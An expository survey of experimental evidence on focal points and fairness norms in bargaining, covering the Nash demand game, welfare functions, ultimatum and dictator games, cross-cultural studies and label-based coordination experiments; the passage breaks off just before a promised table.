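# Focal points and fairness norms in bargaining and social dilemmas: the experimental evidence

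## Several acceptable agreements and no rule for choosing among them

In a bargaining problem, several agreements would each leave everyone better off than no agreement, but the parties differ over which is best. Examples include a union and an employer dividing a firm's profit, and two countries negotiating a trade agreement. Experimental economists reduce such situations to simple games with money payoffs and observe how people settle on one agreement when self-interest alone does not single it out. People often rely on a conspicuous feature of the situation or on a shared idea of what is fair. The conspicuous agreement is very often also the fair one, so much of the experimental work is designed to separate the two influences.

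### Dividing a sum or getting nothing

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1960) presents one of the simplest forms of the problem. Two people who cannot communicate each write down a claim to part of $100. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each person receives what they claimed; otherwise, neither receives anything. Of the 40 people who answered, 36 claimed $50. Two of the remaining four claimed $49 and $49.99.

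Game theorists call this the Nash demand game. The disagreement payoff is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here zero for both. An outcome is efficient (or Pareto-optimal) if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so every division that uses up the whole $100 is efficient, even a very lopsided one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that the concept matters because a generally believed prediction about how everyone will play can come true only if it is an equilibrium. Otherwise, somebody would have a reason to depart from it.

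In the demand game, many pairs of claims meet this requirement. Suppose one person claims $70 and the other $30. If the second raises the claim to $31, the total exceeds $100 and they get nothing; if they lower it to $29, they get a dollar less. The same reasoning applies to the first person, and to claims of $50 and $50 or $99 and $1. Every pair of positive claims that adds up to exactly $100 is therefore an equilibrium. So is the pair in which both people claim the full $100, because both get nothing but neither can do better by changing their claim alone. Equilibrium does exclude some outcomes, such as two claims of $40, where either person could safely ask for more, but it doesn't determine who should get the larger share.

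Economists distinguish tacit bargaining, in which the parties cannot communicate, from explicit bargaining, in which they can exchange offers. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides, argues that the same underlying difficulty occurs in both. Suppose two people can exchange offers until a deadline, and neither loses anything by waiting until then. The only part of each person's strategy that matters in the end is the lowest share they can be brought to accept by the deadline, and these two lowest shares work just like the two claims in the demand game. Any efficient division that both prefer to disagreement is again an equilibrium. In Crawford's view, bargaining is fundamentally a coordination problem, and the outcome depends mainly on what the bargainers believe about each other.

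Theorists have tried to get a single prediction by fixing the bargaining procedure. If two bargainers take turns making offers with no time limit, and each values a dollar one period later at a fraction δ of a dollar now, theory predicts that the first to make an offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the sum. With δ at 0.9 that is about 53%, and it approaches one half as the bargainers become more patient. But few negotiations follow such a strict timetable, and Crawford calls the uniqueness of the prediction fragile. Nash instead made the players slightly unsure which pairs of claims are feasible. As that uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria converge on one division, but players who know that exactly $100 is on the table have no such uncertainty.

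The battle of the sexes is a still simpler game with the same difficulty. Two players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. In Schelling's version, each player names heads or tails. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff in dollars, and the second is player B's.

| | B names heads | B names tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A names heads** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A names tails** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

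The game has two efficient equilibria, one in which both players name heads and one in which both name tails. If the players choose at random, they match half the time and each can expect $1.25. In a third equilibrium, each player names their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then match only 48% of the time, and each can expect $1.20. Even the player who gets less from an agreement receives $2, which is considerably more than either can expect in this third equilibrium.

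### How repetition turns a dilemma into a bargaining problem

A social dilemma looks at first like a different kind of trouble. In a social dilemma each person gains by not contributing, yet all are better off if all contribute. The standard experiment is the linear public goods game. Each of n players starts with an endowment, a sum of money e, and decides how much of it, c, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor r and divides it equally among the players, whatever each of them put in. Player i ends up with

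eᵢ − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Suppose four players have $20 each and r = 1.6. Each dollar put in the pot becomes $1.60, which gives every player 40 cents, so the contributor loses 60 cents and the group gains 60 cents. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps $20. If everyone contributes everything, everyone ends with $32. A player who keeps the $20 while the other three contribute all of theirs ends with $44, and the others end with $24 each. The game is a dilemma whenever r is between 1 and n, because each dollar contributed then increases the group's total but returns less than a dollar to the contributor. If players care only about their own money and meet once, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes, so the problem of choosing among agreements does not arise.

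Two people who will meet again can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single game. Myerson illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players is either friendly or aggressive. Two friendly players get 3 each and two aggressive ones get 2 each; if only one is aggressive, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Played once, the game has one equilibrium, in which both are aggressive. Suppose the same two people then play a second game with two equilibria, a good one worth 5 to each and a bad one worth 2 to each, and both expect the good one if they were both friendly in the dilemma and the bad one otherwise. A player who is aggressive towards a friendly one then gains 2 in the dilemma but loses 3 in the second game, so each does better by staying friendly if the other does.

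The same logic applies when the dilemma is repeated without a known last round. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that both players are friendly until one is aggressive, after which both are always aggressive. A player who breaks the pattern gains 2 once and loses 1 in every later round, so friendliness is stable if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3.

Such a threat can also sustain patterns other than constant friendliness. Suppose both players are friendly for three rounds, and in every fourth round player 1 is aggressive while player 2 stays friendly. Player 1 then averages 3.5 a round and player 2 averages 2.25. Player 2 has good reason to resent this, but 2.25 is still more than the 2 that would follow a breakdown, so this pattern is also an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. So is its mirror image, in which player 2 has the advantage.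 All three patterns are efficient, but the two players rank them differently. A general result called the folk theorem covers such cases. As Myerson explains, repeated games with patient players usually have a wide range of equilibria, each sustained by the expectation that a player who deviates will end up worse off.

This makes the repeated dilemma a bargaining problem too. In a public goods group whose members have unequal incomes, several rules about who should contribute what may each improve on no contributions at all, and the richer and poorer members may favour different ones. An equilibrium of this kind resembles what people ordinarily call a norm. As Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) explain in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, both involve a way one is supposed to behave, a test for whether somebody has departed from it, and a punishment that makes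 departing unprofitable. A fairness norm is a norm about who ought to get or give how much, usually backed by disapproval or punishment.

### Schelling's focal points

Schelling's answer to the problem of many equilibria began with situations in which nobody's interests conflict. In one example, a couple lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. Each wants to go where the other will go, and the other is reasoning in the same way, so they need a place so obvious that each can be sure it is obvious to both. Schelling called this a focal point, and described it as resting on what each person thinks the other "expects him to expect to be expected to do". A focal point is thus an equilibrium that players expect each other to choose because something makes it stand out. Prominence and uniqueness both help. A lost-and-found desk, for example, is no use as a meeting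 place if the store has several.

His more daring claim was that the same mechanism works when interests conflict. Two parachutists who have landed in different places, with identical maps and no radio, may both head for the one bridge on the map, even if one has much further to walk, because that one cannot propose anywhere else. In the coin game above, heads favours player A, yet 15 of the 22 people whom Schelling put in B's position chose heads, as did 16 of the 22 in A's. If every A is paired with every B, their answers match in about 58% of cases, which is better than chance, but not by much. If they had all held out for $3, they would all have earned nothing.

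Details that don't affect the payoffs can also change the focal point. Schelling asked people to imagine two taxpayers with incomes of $100 and $150 who must together pay $25 in tax. Each writes down a share without communicating, and if the shares fall short of $25, each has to pay the full $25. Logically, this is another division of a fixed sum, and an even split would be $12.50 each. Most respondents in both roles, 7 of 10 with the lower income and 5 of 6 with the higher, chose $10 and $15, in proportion to the incomes. When he added information about family size and spending habits, the incomes no longer stood out, and the usual answer was an even split.

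Schelling had no comparable test for bargaining with full communication, and he argued by analogy. Both sides would usually accept any of a range of outcomes rather than have no agreement, so anyone who insists on a particular figure may still be willing to retreat from it, and the other side knows this. Talks end at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat further. Schelling thought that someone who comes down from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, while someone who comes down to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. He conceded that tacit coordination alone would make this only a guess about explicit bargaining, and he relied on the fact that real negotiations often end in round numbers, equal shares or the terms of an earlier settlement. His argument is plausible, but his respondents were, in his own words, an unscientific sample, and the argument needed to be tested in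 proper experiments.

### Why an equal split proves less than a letter

Such experiments have to account for the fact that people may choose $50 because they think equal division is right, as well as because it is conspicuous. Schelling noted that a 50–50 split might seem fair, might reflect equal bargaining power, or might simply be the outcome that each person knows the other has in mind. He took people's success at coordinating without communication as evidence for the last explanation. This evidence is rather weak, because a person who wants an equal share for its own sake, and supposes that others want the same, will claim $50 in the tacit game too.

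*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), distinguishes between payoff-based and label-based focal points. Payoff-based focal points stand out because of the payoffs themselves, as with an equal split or the agreement with the largest total payoff. Label-based focal points stand out because of names, positions or other details that don't affect the payoffs. For example, if the players in a battle of the sexes are called King and Duke, the names may suggest the equilibrium that favours King, even though they don't change the payoff table.

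Equal payoffs in an experiment have several possible explanations. The players may dislike inequality, want to return kindness, feel guilty about letting somebody down, or be following a social norm that they would be uncomfortable breaking. Isoni and colleagues point out that each of these could produce an equal split even without a coordination problem. Players are much less likely to care about a label, such as the letter X, for its own sake. If two groups play games with identical payoffs, and the players agree more often when one option has a conspicuous name, their preferences over distributions of money cannot explain the difference. For this reason, most experimental tests of focal points have changed the labels and left the payoffs alone.

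A label effect shows that people can use a conspicuous detail to coordinate, but it does not show how much this kind of coordination contributes to the popularity of equal splits in other games. Isoni and colleagues concede that a cue with no bearing on the payoffs may still be prominent because of real-world ideas of value, as is plainly true of King and Duke. Precedents and earlier entitlements are even harder to treat as neutral cues, because people may regard them as reasons why somebody deserves more.

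### Four ways to rank the agreements

If people choose agreements for their fairness, we need to specify what fairness recommends. Economists have several formulas for this, called welfare functions, which rank outcomes for the whole group. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two payoffs, d₁ and d₂ the disagreement payoffs, and m₁ and m₂ the most each person could get in any available agreement. Stastny and colleagues list four welfare functions that recur in the literature.

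| Welfare function | What it compares | Which outcome it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | x₁ + x₂ | the largest sum |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of x₁ − d₁ and x₂ − d₂ | the efficient outcome where this is largest |
| Nash product | (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) | the largest product |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the gap between (x₁ − d₁)/(x₂ − d₂) and (m₁ − d₁)/(m₂ − d₂) | the efficient outcome with the smallest gap |

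The utilitarian function selects the outcome with the largest total gain, and the egalitarian function selects the one that maximises the smallest individual gain. The other two are less familiar, and each comes from a list of conditions that a reasonable solution should meet.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, measured each person's gains on a utility scale with no fixed unit, so multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten should make no difference. He also allowed agreements to settle a matter by lottery. He required the solution to be efficient, to give equal gains whenever the situation is symmetric, and to be consistent: if an agreement is the solution for a large set of possibilities, it should remain the solution when some of the others are removed. These requirements select the agreement with the largest product of gains. To prove this, the units can be chosen so that this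 agreement is at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have gains adding up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All the possibilities therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set bounded by the line on which gains add up to 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1), so by consistency it is also the solution of the original problem. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself.

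Not everyone accepts the consistency condition. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with the requirement that a person should not end up worse off when the possibilities open to that person improve. They proved that the resulting four axioms also lead to exactly one solution, which differs from Nash's. Their solution gives both people the same proportion of the most each could have hoped for, or as close to that as the available agreements allow.

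With only three agreements to choose from, the arithmetic is easy. In both of the following problems the disagreement payoffs are zero.

| Agreement | Sum | Smaller payoff | Nash product | Kalai–Smorodinsky gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First problem* | | | | |
| (7, 7) | 14 | 7 | 49 | 0 |
| (10, 3) | 13 | 3 | 30 | 2.33 |
| (3, 10) | 13 | 3 | 30 | 0.70 |
| *Second problem* | | | | |
| (12, 3) | 15 | 3 | 36 | 2.00 |
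| (8, 5) | 13 | 5 | 40 | 0.40 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | 6 | 36 | 1.00 |

In the first problem, all four functions select (7, 7), so two people with quite different views about fairness would agree on the outcome. In the second, the utilitarian function selects (12, 3), the egalitarian function selects (6, 6), and the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select (8, 5).

The two problems differ in symmetry. A two-player game is symmetric if for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b) the pair (b, a) is also attainable, and asymmetric otherwise. In a symmetric game no impartial rule has grounds for favouring one player, so equal treatment is the natural choice. Treating the players equally may require a coin toss. If the first problem had offered (6, 6) instead of (7, 7), the utilitarian would have preferred either of the unequal agreements, which total 13, and the egalitarian would have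 preferred (6, 6). Tossing a fair coin that both players can see to decide between (10, 3) and (3, 10) gives each an expected 6.5 and keeps the total at 13, which ought to satisfy both the utilitarian and the egalitarian. Stastny and colleagues claim that the functions agree in symmetric games, provided the players have such a coin.

Allowing lotteries does not resolve the asymmetric problem. The Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both switch to a fair coin toss between (12, 3) and (6, 6), which gives the first player 9 and the second 4.5 on average. The utilitarian rule still selects (12, 3) and the egalitarian rule still selects (6, 6), so there are three different recommendations, as before. Payoff-based focal points do not settle the choice either, because (6, 6) stands out for its equality and (12, 3) for its total. Asymmetry therefore makes agreement harder even for people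 who sincerely want to be fair.

Players can also choose a fairness rule out of self-interest. The first player does best under the utilitarian rule and the second under the egalitarian one. The economist Nalebuff (2019) expects that when two ways of looking at a negotiation lead to different outcomes, each side will take the one that favours it. He had faced such a conflict himself, over $5 million in savings on ingredients, in a negotiation with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. A conflict between parties who follow different defensible fairness rules is a normative disagreement, whether or not the parties are sincere. It can arise even between artificial agents trained separately on different welfare functions.

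Welfare functions can still rule out some agreements in asymmetric games. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both agreements are efficient, but the second has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality. No impartial welfare function would select it, so a player who insisted on it could hardly defend it as fair.

### What laboratory games leave out

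To find out which agreements people reach, economists pay them according to the outcome. Participants then take the game seriously because a careless or stubborn choice costs them money, and the researcher can write down the payoffs. But these payoffs don't include everything the players care about. Someone who would give up $2 to avoid an unfair result values the outcomes differently from the payoff table. The table also doesn't show players' attitudes to risk, on which Nash's theory depends. Real negotiations, as Isoni and colleagues observe, usually concern several things at once, while an experiment reduces them to a sum of money.

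Experimenters usually keep participants anonymous. In one well-known series of bargaining experiments that Crawford describes, participants bargained at terminals with an on-screen countdown to the deadline. They could not see one another, and a monitor checked their messages for clues to identity. Anonymity prevents friendship, attraction and fear of reprisals after the session from influencing the bargaining. It also removes the effects of reputation and the prospect of meeting again, which may be what sustains fairness norms in ordinary life.

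Researchers also choose whether people play once or repeatedly. Playing once tests more cleanly whether a cue works by itself, because no earlier agreement can serve as a precedent, but newcomers may misunderstand an unfamiliar game. Repeated play gives them time to learn and makes punishment possible. It also lets a group's first few rounds shape the rest, so a pattern that looks like a general rule of fairness may depend a good deal on how that group happened to start.

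## The ultimatum game and the equal split

In the Nash demand game, both people name their claims at the same time, but in the ultimatum game, one person goes first. A proposer suggests how to divide a fixed sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, each takes the suggested share; otherwise both get nothing. There is no second round. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the first experiment on this game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

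If both players care only about their own money, theory predicts that the responder will accept any positive amount, because it is better than nothing, and that the proposer will foresee this and offer the smallest possible amount. Yet, as in the demand game, every division of the sum is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, as Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything below $4 out of $10, the proposer does best to offer exactly $4. The usual argument for predicting the smallest offer is that the responder's threat is empty, because a selfish responder who was actually offered $3 would take it.

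Güth wanted the simplest bargaining situation that still involved strategy, without the face-to-face negotiation of many earlier experiments. His 21 proposers each had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. According to Falk, whose lecture slides *Bargaining experiments* summarise the results, they offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered exactly half. When the experiment was repeated a week later, the average fell to 32%, only 2 of the 21 offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the offers. One responder in the study turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. The selfish prediction failed badly, but most proposers did not offer an equal split, even the first time.

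### What later experiments found

Later work found more support for the equal split. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Tisserand's *Ultimatum game*, a later meta-analysis of 97 results, found a weighted average offer of 42.3%. The most common offer is usually half. Falk pooled nine samples with 875 offers in total, of which 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum and fewer than 4% were below 20%.

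Responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. Güth and Kocher report that the acceptance rate drops quickly towards zero for offers below 20%. An offer of 20% leaves the proposer with 80%, so it earns more on average than a certain 50% only if more than 62.5% of responders accept it. Given the actual rejection rates, even a selfish proposer would earn the most by offering either half or about 40%. The overall rejection rate depends partly on procedure. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher in studies that asked responders to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept.

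Most of the evidence suggests that proposers offer a similar share when the stakes are larger. The median sum in the 75 results analysed by Oosterbeek and colleagues was only $10, but some experiments used sums of up to 17.6% of a country's annual income per person. Moving from the smallest stake to the largest lowered the predicted offer by less than 6 percentage points. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), a meta-analysis, puts the effect on ultimatum offers at almost zero. In the online experiment reported in *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount*, however, the share offered fell as the sum grew. Responders are more sensitive to the stakes than proposers are, but their rejection rate falls only slowly as the sum rises. In the regressions by Oosterbeek and colleagues, making the whole sum 48% larger reduced rejections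 by as much as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. When Hoffman, McCabe and Smith had Americans divide $100, some responders still refused as much as $30.

Another doubt is whether the participants had understood the game. In a 1985 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, which Falk describes, the first player proposed a division of 100 pence. If the second player rejected it, the sum shrank to 25 pence and the second player made a final offer. Selfish players would settle at once on about 25 pence for the second player, who could expect no more by waiting. First-time proposers mostly offered 50 pence. When participants who had been responders took a turn as proposers, the most common offer was 25 pence, and Binmore, Shaked and Sutton concluded that a little experience was enough to bring play into line with the theory. But their instructions had told participants that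 they would be doing the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Güth and Tietz then tried two-round games in which the theory predicts that one side will get 90% of the money. Offers were far from that split, and they moved closer to an equal one as participants gained experience.

### Generosity or fear of rejection

A proposer who offers half may want to be fair, or may only expect the responder to reject a smaller offer. The dictator game separates these motives because the responder has to accept whatever the proposer gives. Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994, with sums of $5 and $10. In the ultimatum game, 82% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money. In the dictator game, the most common gift was nothing, although a second cluster of gifts remained around the equal split. Participants were less generous in the dictator game only when they played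 for real money, not when they imagined the situation.

In Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games, the average gift was about 28% of the sum. The average ultimatum offer is 40%, but attributing only the 12-point difference to fear of rejection gives generosity too much credit, because dictators' gifts change a great deal with the details of the experiment. In *Incentivization matters*, Grech, Nax and Soos (2025) reanalysed Engel's data and found that dictators give less when every participant plays both roles. Anonymity matters more. In most experiments, participants are anonymous to each other but not to the experimenter. When Hoffman, McCabe and Smith made dictators anonymous to the experimenter too, about 70% gave nothing and almost none gave more than 30%. Falk wonders whether such elaborate secrecy might itself suggest to people that they are expected to be selfish. Either way,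 much of what dictators ordinarily give seems to depend on somebody seeing it.

The same precaution made little difference to offers in the ultimatum game, which Bolton and Zwick ran with and without anonymity towards the experimenter. They also ran an "impunity game", in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps the proposed share. In the last five of the ten rounds, every proposer made the offer that selfishness predicts. Proposers stopped offering anything like half when a rejection could not hurt them, which is hard to explain if they had been offering it out of fairness. For most proposers, then, the equal split looks like a sensible response to what responders will do. But fear of rejection cannot explain why responders give up real money to reject an offer.

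### Why responders refuse

Games with counter-offers suggest that responders are unlikely to reject offers in order to get more money. In a study by Ochs and Roth, responders rejected 16% of 760 first offers, and in 81% of those cases they then asked for less money than they had turned down, but for a larger share of a smaller sum. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, conclude that people reject low offers only when they know the offer is a small share.

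Fehr and Schmidt proposed the best-known formula for such behaviour in 1999. A player's utility is their own payoff minus a penalty for inequality, and the penalty is different for being behind and being ahead:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − a × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − b × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here xᵢ is the player's own payoff and xⱼ is the other player's. The envy parameter a measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and b measures how much the player dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a and less than 1.

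Let the sum be 1 and the offer be x, with x below one half. A responder who accepts gets x while the proposer gets 1 − x, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2x and has utility

x − a(1 − 2x) = (1 + 2a)x − a.

If the responder rejects the offer, both players get nothing, so there is no inequality and the responder's utility is 0. The responder therefore rejects when (1 + 2a)x < a, or equivalently when the share x is below a/(1 + 2a). This threshold is 0 for a selfish responder (a = 0), one quarter for a = 0.5, and one third for a = 1. It stays below one half however large a becomes, so no responder of this kind would refuse an equal split.

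Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of these parameters from 40 articles. The mean of a was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The threshold is 24% of the sum at the mean and ranges from 19% to 28% over the interval. This agrees fairly well with the range in which responders start to refuse in large numbers.

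The formula predicts dictators' behavior less well. A dictator who gives away x has utility (1 − x) − b(1 − 2x), which is linear in x. The dictator should keep everything if b is below one half, because each cent given away lowers utility, and give exactly half if b is above one half. The formula therefore predicts that nobody gives 20% or 30%, yet many people do. Nunnari and Pozzi's mean for b is 0.331, which implies that the average person would give nothing.

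Fehr and Schmidt's formula can also explain a version of the game with nine competing proposers. Each offers part of $10 to a single responder, who can accept only the best offer. Prasnikar and Roth found that the mean offer was $8.90 from the start, and that offers soon rose to nearly the whole $10. On Fehr and Schmidt's account, these players need not have different preferences from people who refuse a small share in the two-person game. A proposer who holds out for a fairer division will lose to another proposer, and the outcome will still be unequal. Purely selfish players would make the same offers, so the market game is not evidence that people care about inequality.

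Rabin (1993) instead bases his theory on kindness. People compare what another player intends to give them with what that player could have given, and they want to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. On this view, a responder rejects a low offer because it is unkind. Bicchieri (2006) explains the same refusal by a social norm. People follow a sharing rule if they believe that enough others follow it and that others expect them to do so, and a responder who rejects a low offer is objecting to a breach of that rule.

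Ordinary ultimatum games cannot show whether responders reject low offers out of envy or because the offers violate a norm. Suppose, in a simplified version of the norm account, that the rule entitles the responder to a share n, and that the responder loses k units of utility for each unit by which the offered share x falls short of n. The responder then rejects if x − k(n − x) is below 0, which means any share below kn/(1 + k). If the rule is an equal split, n is one half, and setting k = 2a gives a/(1 + 2a), which is Fehr and Schmidt's threshold. The two accounts therefore fit any set of rejections equally well. To separate them, an experimenter has to keep the money the same and change either how the offer came about or what people think the rule is.

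How the offer came about does make a difference. In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) report that responders are more likely to accept a division of 9 to 1 if it results from chance, or if the rules force the proposer to make an unfair offer. The inequality is the same in each case, so a player who cares only about the outcome should reject it just as often. Both Rabin and Bicchieri can explain the difference, since nobody has been unkind or broken a rule. The "best-shot" game leads to a similar conclusion. Two players contribute in turn to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. In the version Falk describes, if the first player contributes nothing, the second can contribute four units, which gives the first player $3.70 and the second $0.42, or a smaller amount, which also gives lopsided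 payoffs. Prasnikar and Roth found that players settled on the $3.70 and $0.42 outcome even when they all knew the payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that a second player with an envy parameter above about 0.22 would instead contribute nothing and leave both with zero. Second players plausibly accepted the unequal outcome because the first player had no fair alternative. Contributing one unit would have left the first player with $0.18 and the second with $1.00.

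The norm account explains the effect of changing the apparent rule better than Rabin's does. Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, and hardly anyone then split the sum equally. Proposers offered about a third. This result is ambiguous, because players who subtracted what they had paid might still have been trying to equalise their gains. Hoffman and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving the proposer's role to whoever did better in a quiz, so that nobody paid for it. Equal splits again became less common. Rabin measures kindness from the midpoint of what the other player could have given, which a quiz does not change. But a quiz can change people's ideas of who deserves more. If the responder's rightful share falls from one half to one third, the norm formula with k = 1 lowers the rejection threshold from one quarter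 to one sixth. How the same choice is described also has an effect. In *Taking games*, Flage (2024) analysed 39 experiments in which dictators took money from the other player instead of giving it, and found that they left the other player with more than in the usual version.

A neglected part of the 1982 study suggests that people must also notice the unfairness. Güth and his colleagues had one player divide 5 black and 9 white chips into two piles, and the other choose a pile. Every chip was worth 2 to the first player, while the second valued black chips at 2 and white ones at 1. If both players are selfish, the first puts the colours in separate piles and the second takes the black pile, so they earn 18 and 10. Taking the white pile instead would lower the second player's earnings by only 1 and the first player's by 8. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone with an envy parameter above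 one seventh should do this. Yet van Damme and colleagues observe that the selfish prediction works much better in this game than in the ultimatum game. They suggest that it takes some calculation to see that the outcome is unfair, whereas an offer of 10% is obviously unfair. An equal split of a sum of money is thus both a norm and a focal point in Schelling's sense, and the ultimatum game makes the equal split unusually easy to see.

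No single account explains all of these results. The evidence on offers that were forced or set by chance counts against a theory based only on outcomes, and the quiz results favour a norm that depends on the situation. But a norm account is hard to refute if researchers can choose its rule after seeing the results, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes predictions that can fail.

### The same game in other societies

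If responders enforce a norm, offers should vary with local norms. Roth and colleagues tested this in 1991 in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo, taking care to match the translations, the purchasing power of the stakes and the participants' backgrounds. In the first round, the most common offer was half in all four cities. By the tenth, it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but 40% or 45% in Tokyo and 40% in Jerusalem. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept any given offer up to 60%, followed by those in Tokyo, so proposers in both cities had good reason to offer less. In a market version of the game, where proposers competed, the results were nearly the same in all four cities.

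Henrich and colleagues, a team of anthropologists and economists, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, some of which they divided into several groups. The table shows part of their results, as Falk reproduces them.

| Group | Country | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camp | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
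| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza, big camp | Tanzania | 40% | 5 of 26 |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |

No group behaved as selfish players would, but offers varied far more between groups than between students in different countries. The Lamalera of Indonesia made the highest average offer, 58%. The Machiguenga most often offered 15% or 25%, and almost nobody refused. The Tsimané never rejected an offer, yet proposers gave away more than a third, so rejections in the experiment cannot explain their generosity.

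Mean offers were higher in societies where people relied more on market exchange in their daily lives (market integration), and in those where livelihoods depended more on cooperation beyond the family. The Lamalera, for instance, live by whaling, which needs large crews and rules for dividing the catch. Henrich and colleagues inferred that people bring the rules they use in ordinary life to an unfamiliar game, which is close to Bicchieri's account.

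That interpretation rests on fairly little data. The regression compares whole societies, so it has only about one observation per group, regardless of how many people played. Some samples were also tiny, with just 16 offers from the Achuar of Ecuador. Different researchers ran the game in different places, without the close control that Roth and colleagues had attempted. Behavior also varied within societies. Average offers in the big and small Hadza camps differed by 13 percentage points, about two-fifths of the full range from the Machiguenga to the Lamalera. Finally, the correlation doesn't establish whether taking part in markets leads people to share with strangers, or whether people who already do so find it easier to trade.

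Oosterbeek and colleagues raise a similar objection to cross-country studies in general. Most of these studies use one city to represent a whole country, so they cannot show whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but a later study by Buchan and colleagues found the reverse. In their meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant difference between world regions in what proposers offer, though Asian responders rejected offers more often than American ones. Of the national characteristics they tried, including individualism, trust, income and inequality, only respect for authority predicted offers, which were lower where respect was greater. They did not test market integration. Their closest measure was a survey question on whether competition is good, which does not measure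 how much people depend on markets for their food.

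## Agreeing without talking, with only labels to go by

An equal offer in the ultimatum game is both conspicuous and fair, so experimenters use arbitrary labels to study focal points separately from fairness. In the simplest experiments, two players choose between named options and earn money only if they choose the same one.

### Matching when nobody has a favourite

The easiest case is a pure coordination game, in which every successful match pays both players the same amount. Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails in such a game, and 36 named heads. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) confirmed in *The Nature of Salience* that people easily find focal points when they play such games for real money. In some of their games, both players saw the same circles and squares on a grid and had to assign the circles to the squares in the same way. Joining each circle to the nearest square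 was an effective rule, although nothing in the payoffs favoured it.

To measure success, experimenters usually calculate the expected coordination rate, which is the probability that two participants drawn at random would choose the same option. It uses everyone's choices, so it doesn't depend on who happened to meet whom. If a share p of the players choose X and the rest choose Y, the rate is approximately

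p² + (1 − p)².

When the two players have different roles, and a share p of those in one role and q of those in the other choose X, the rate is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A modest preference for one label improves coordination only slightly. If 60% of players in both roles choose X, pairs match only 52% of the time.

### What ten cents did to a shared label

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether labels still help players coordinate when they disagree about which match is best. Participants were anonymously paired with a classmate, and each circled either X or Y (instructions in the *Web Appendix*). When matching on either letter paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so the expected coordination rate was 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%.

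The experimenters then changed the payoffs so that a match on X gave player 1 $5 and player 2 slightly more, while a match on Y did the reverse. Crawford and his co-authors call these versions asymmetric because the two players receive different amounts. In the stricter sense the games are symmetric, because the payoffs for X mirror those for Y, and they have the structure of a battle of the sexes.

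To see whether the label still helped, we need to know how often the players would match without it. One benchmark is the mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Let L be the larger payoff and S the smaller, and suppose player 2 chooses X with probability q. Player 1 can expect qS from choosing X and (1 − q)L from choosing Y. Player 1 has no reason to prefer either option if these are equal, which requires q = L/(L + S). So player 2 chooses X, their own favourite, with probability L/(L + S), and by the same reasoning player 1 chooses Y with that probability. The chance that both choose X is then LS/(L + S)², and the chance that both choose Y is the same. Together they match with probability

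2LS/(L + S)².

The table compares this benchmark with the observed rates, which Isoni and colleagues give in their survey.

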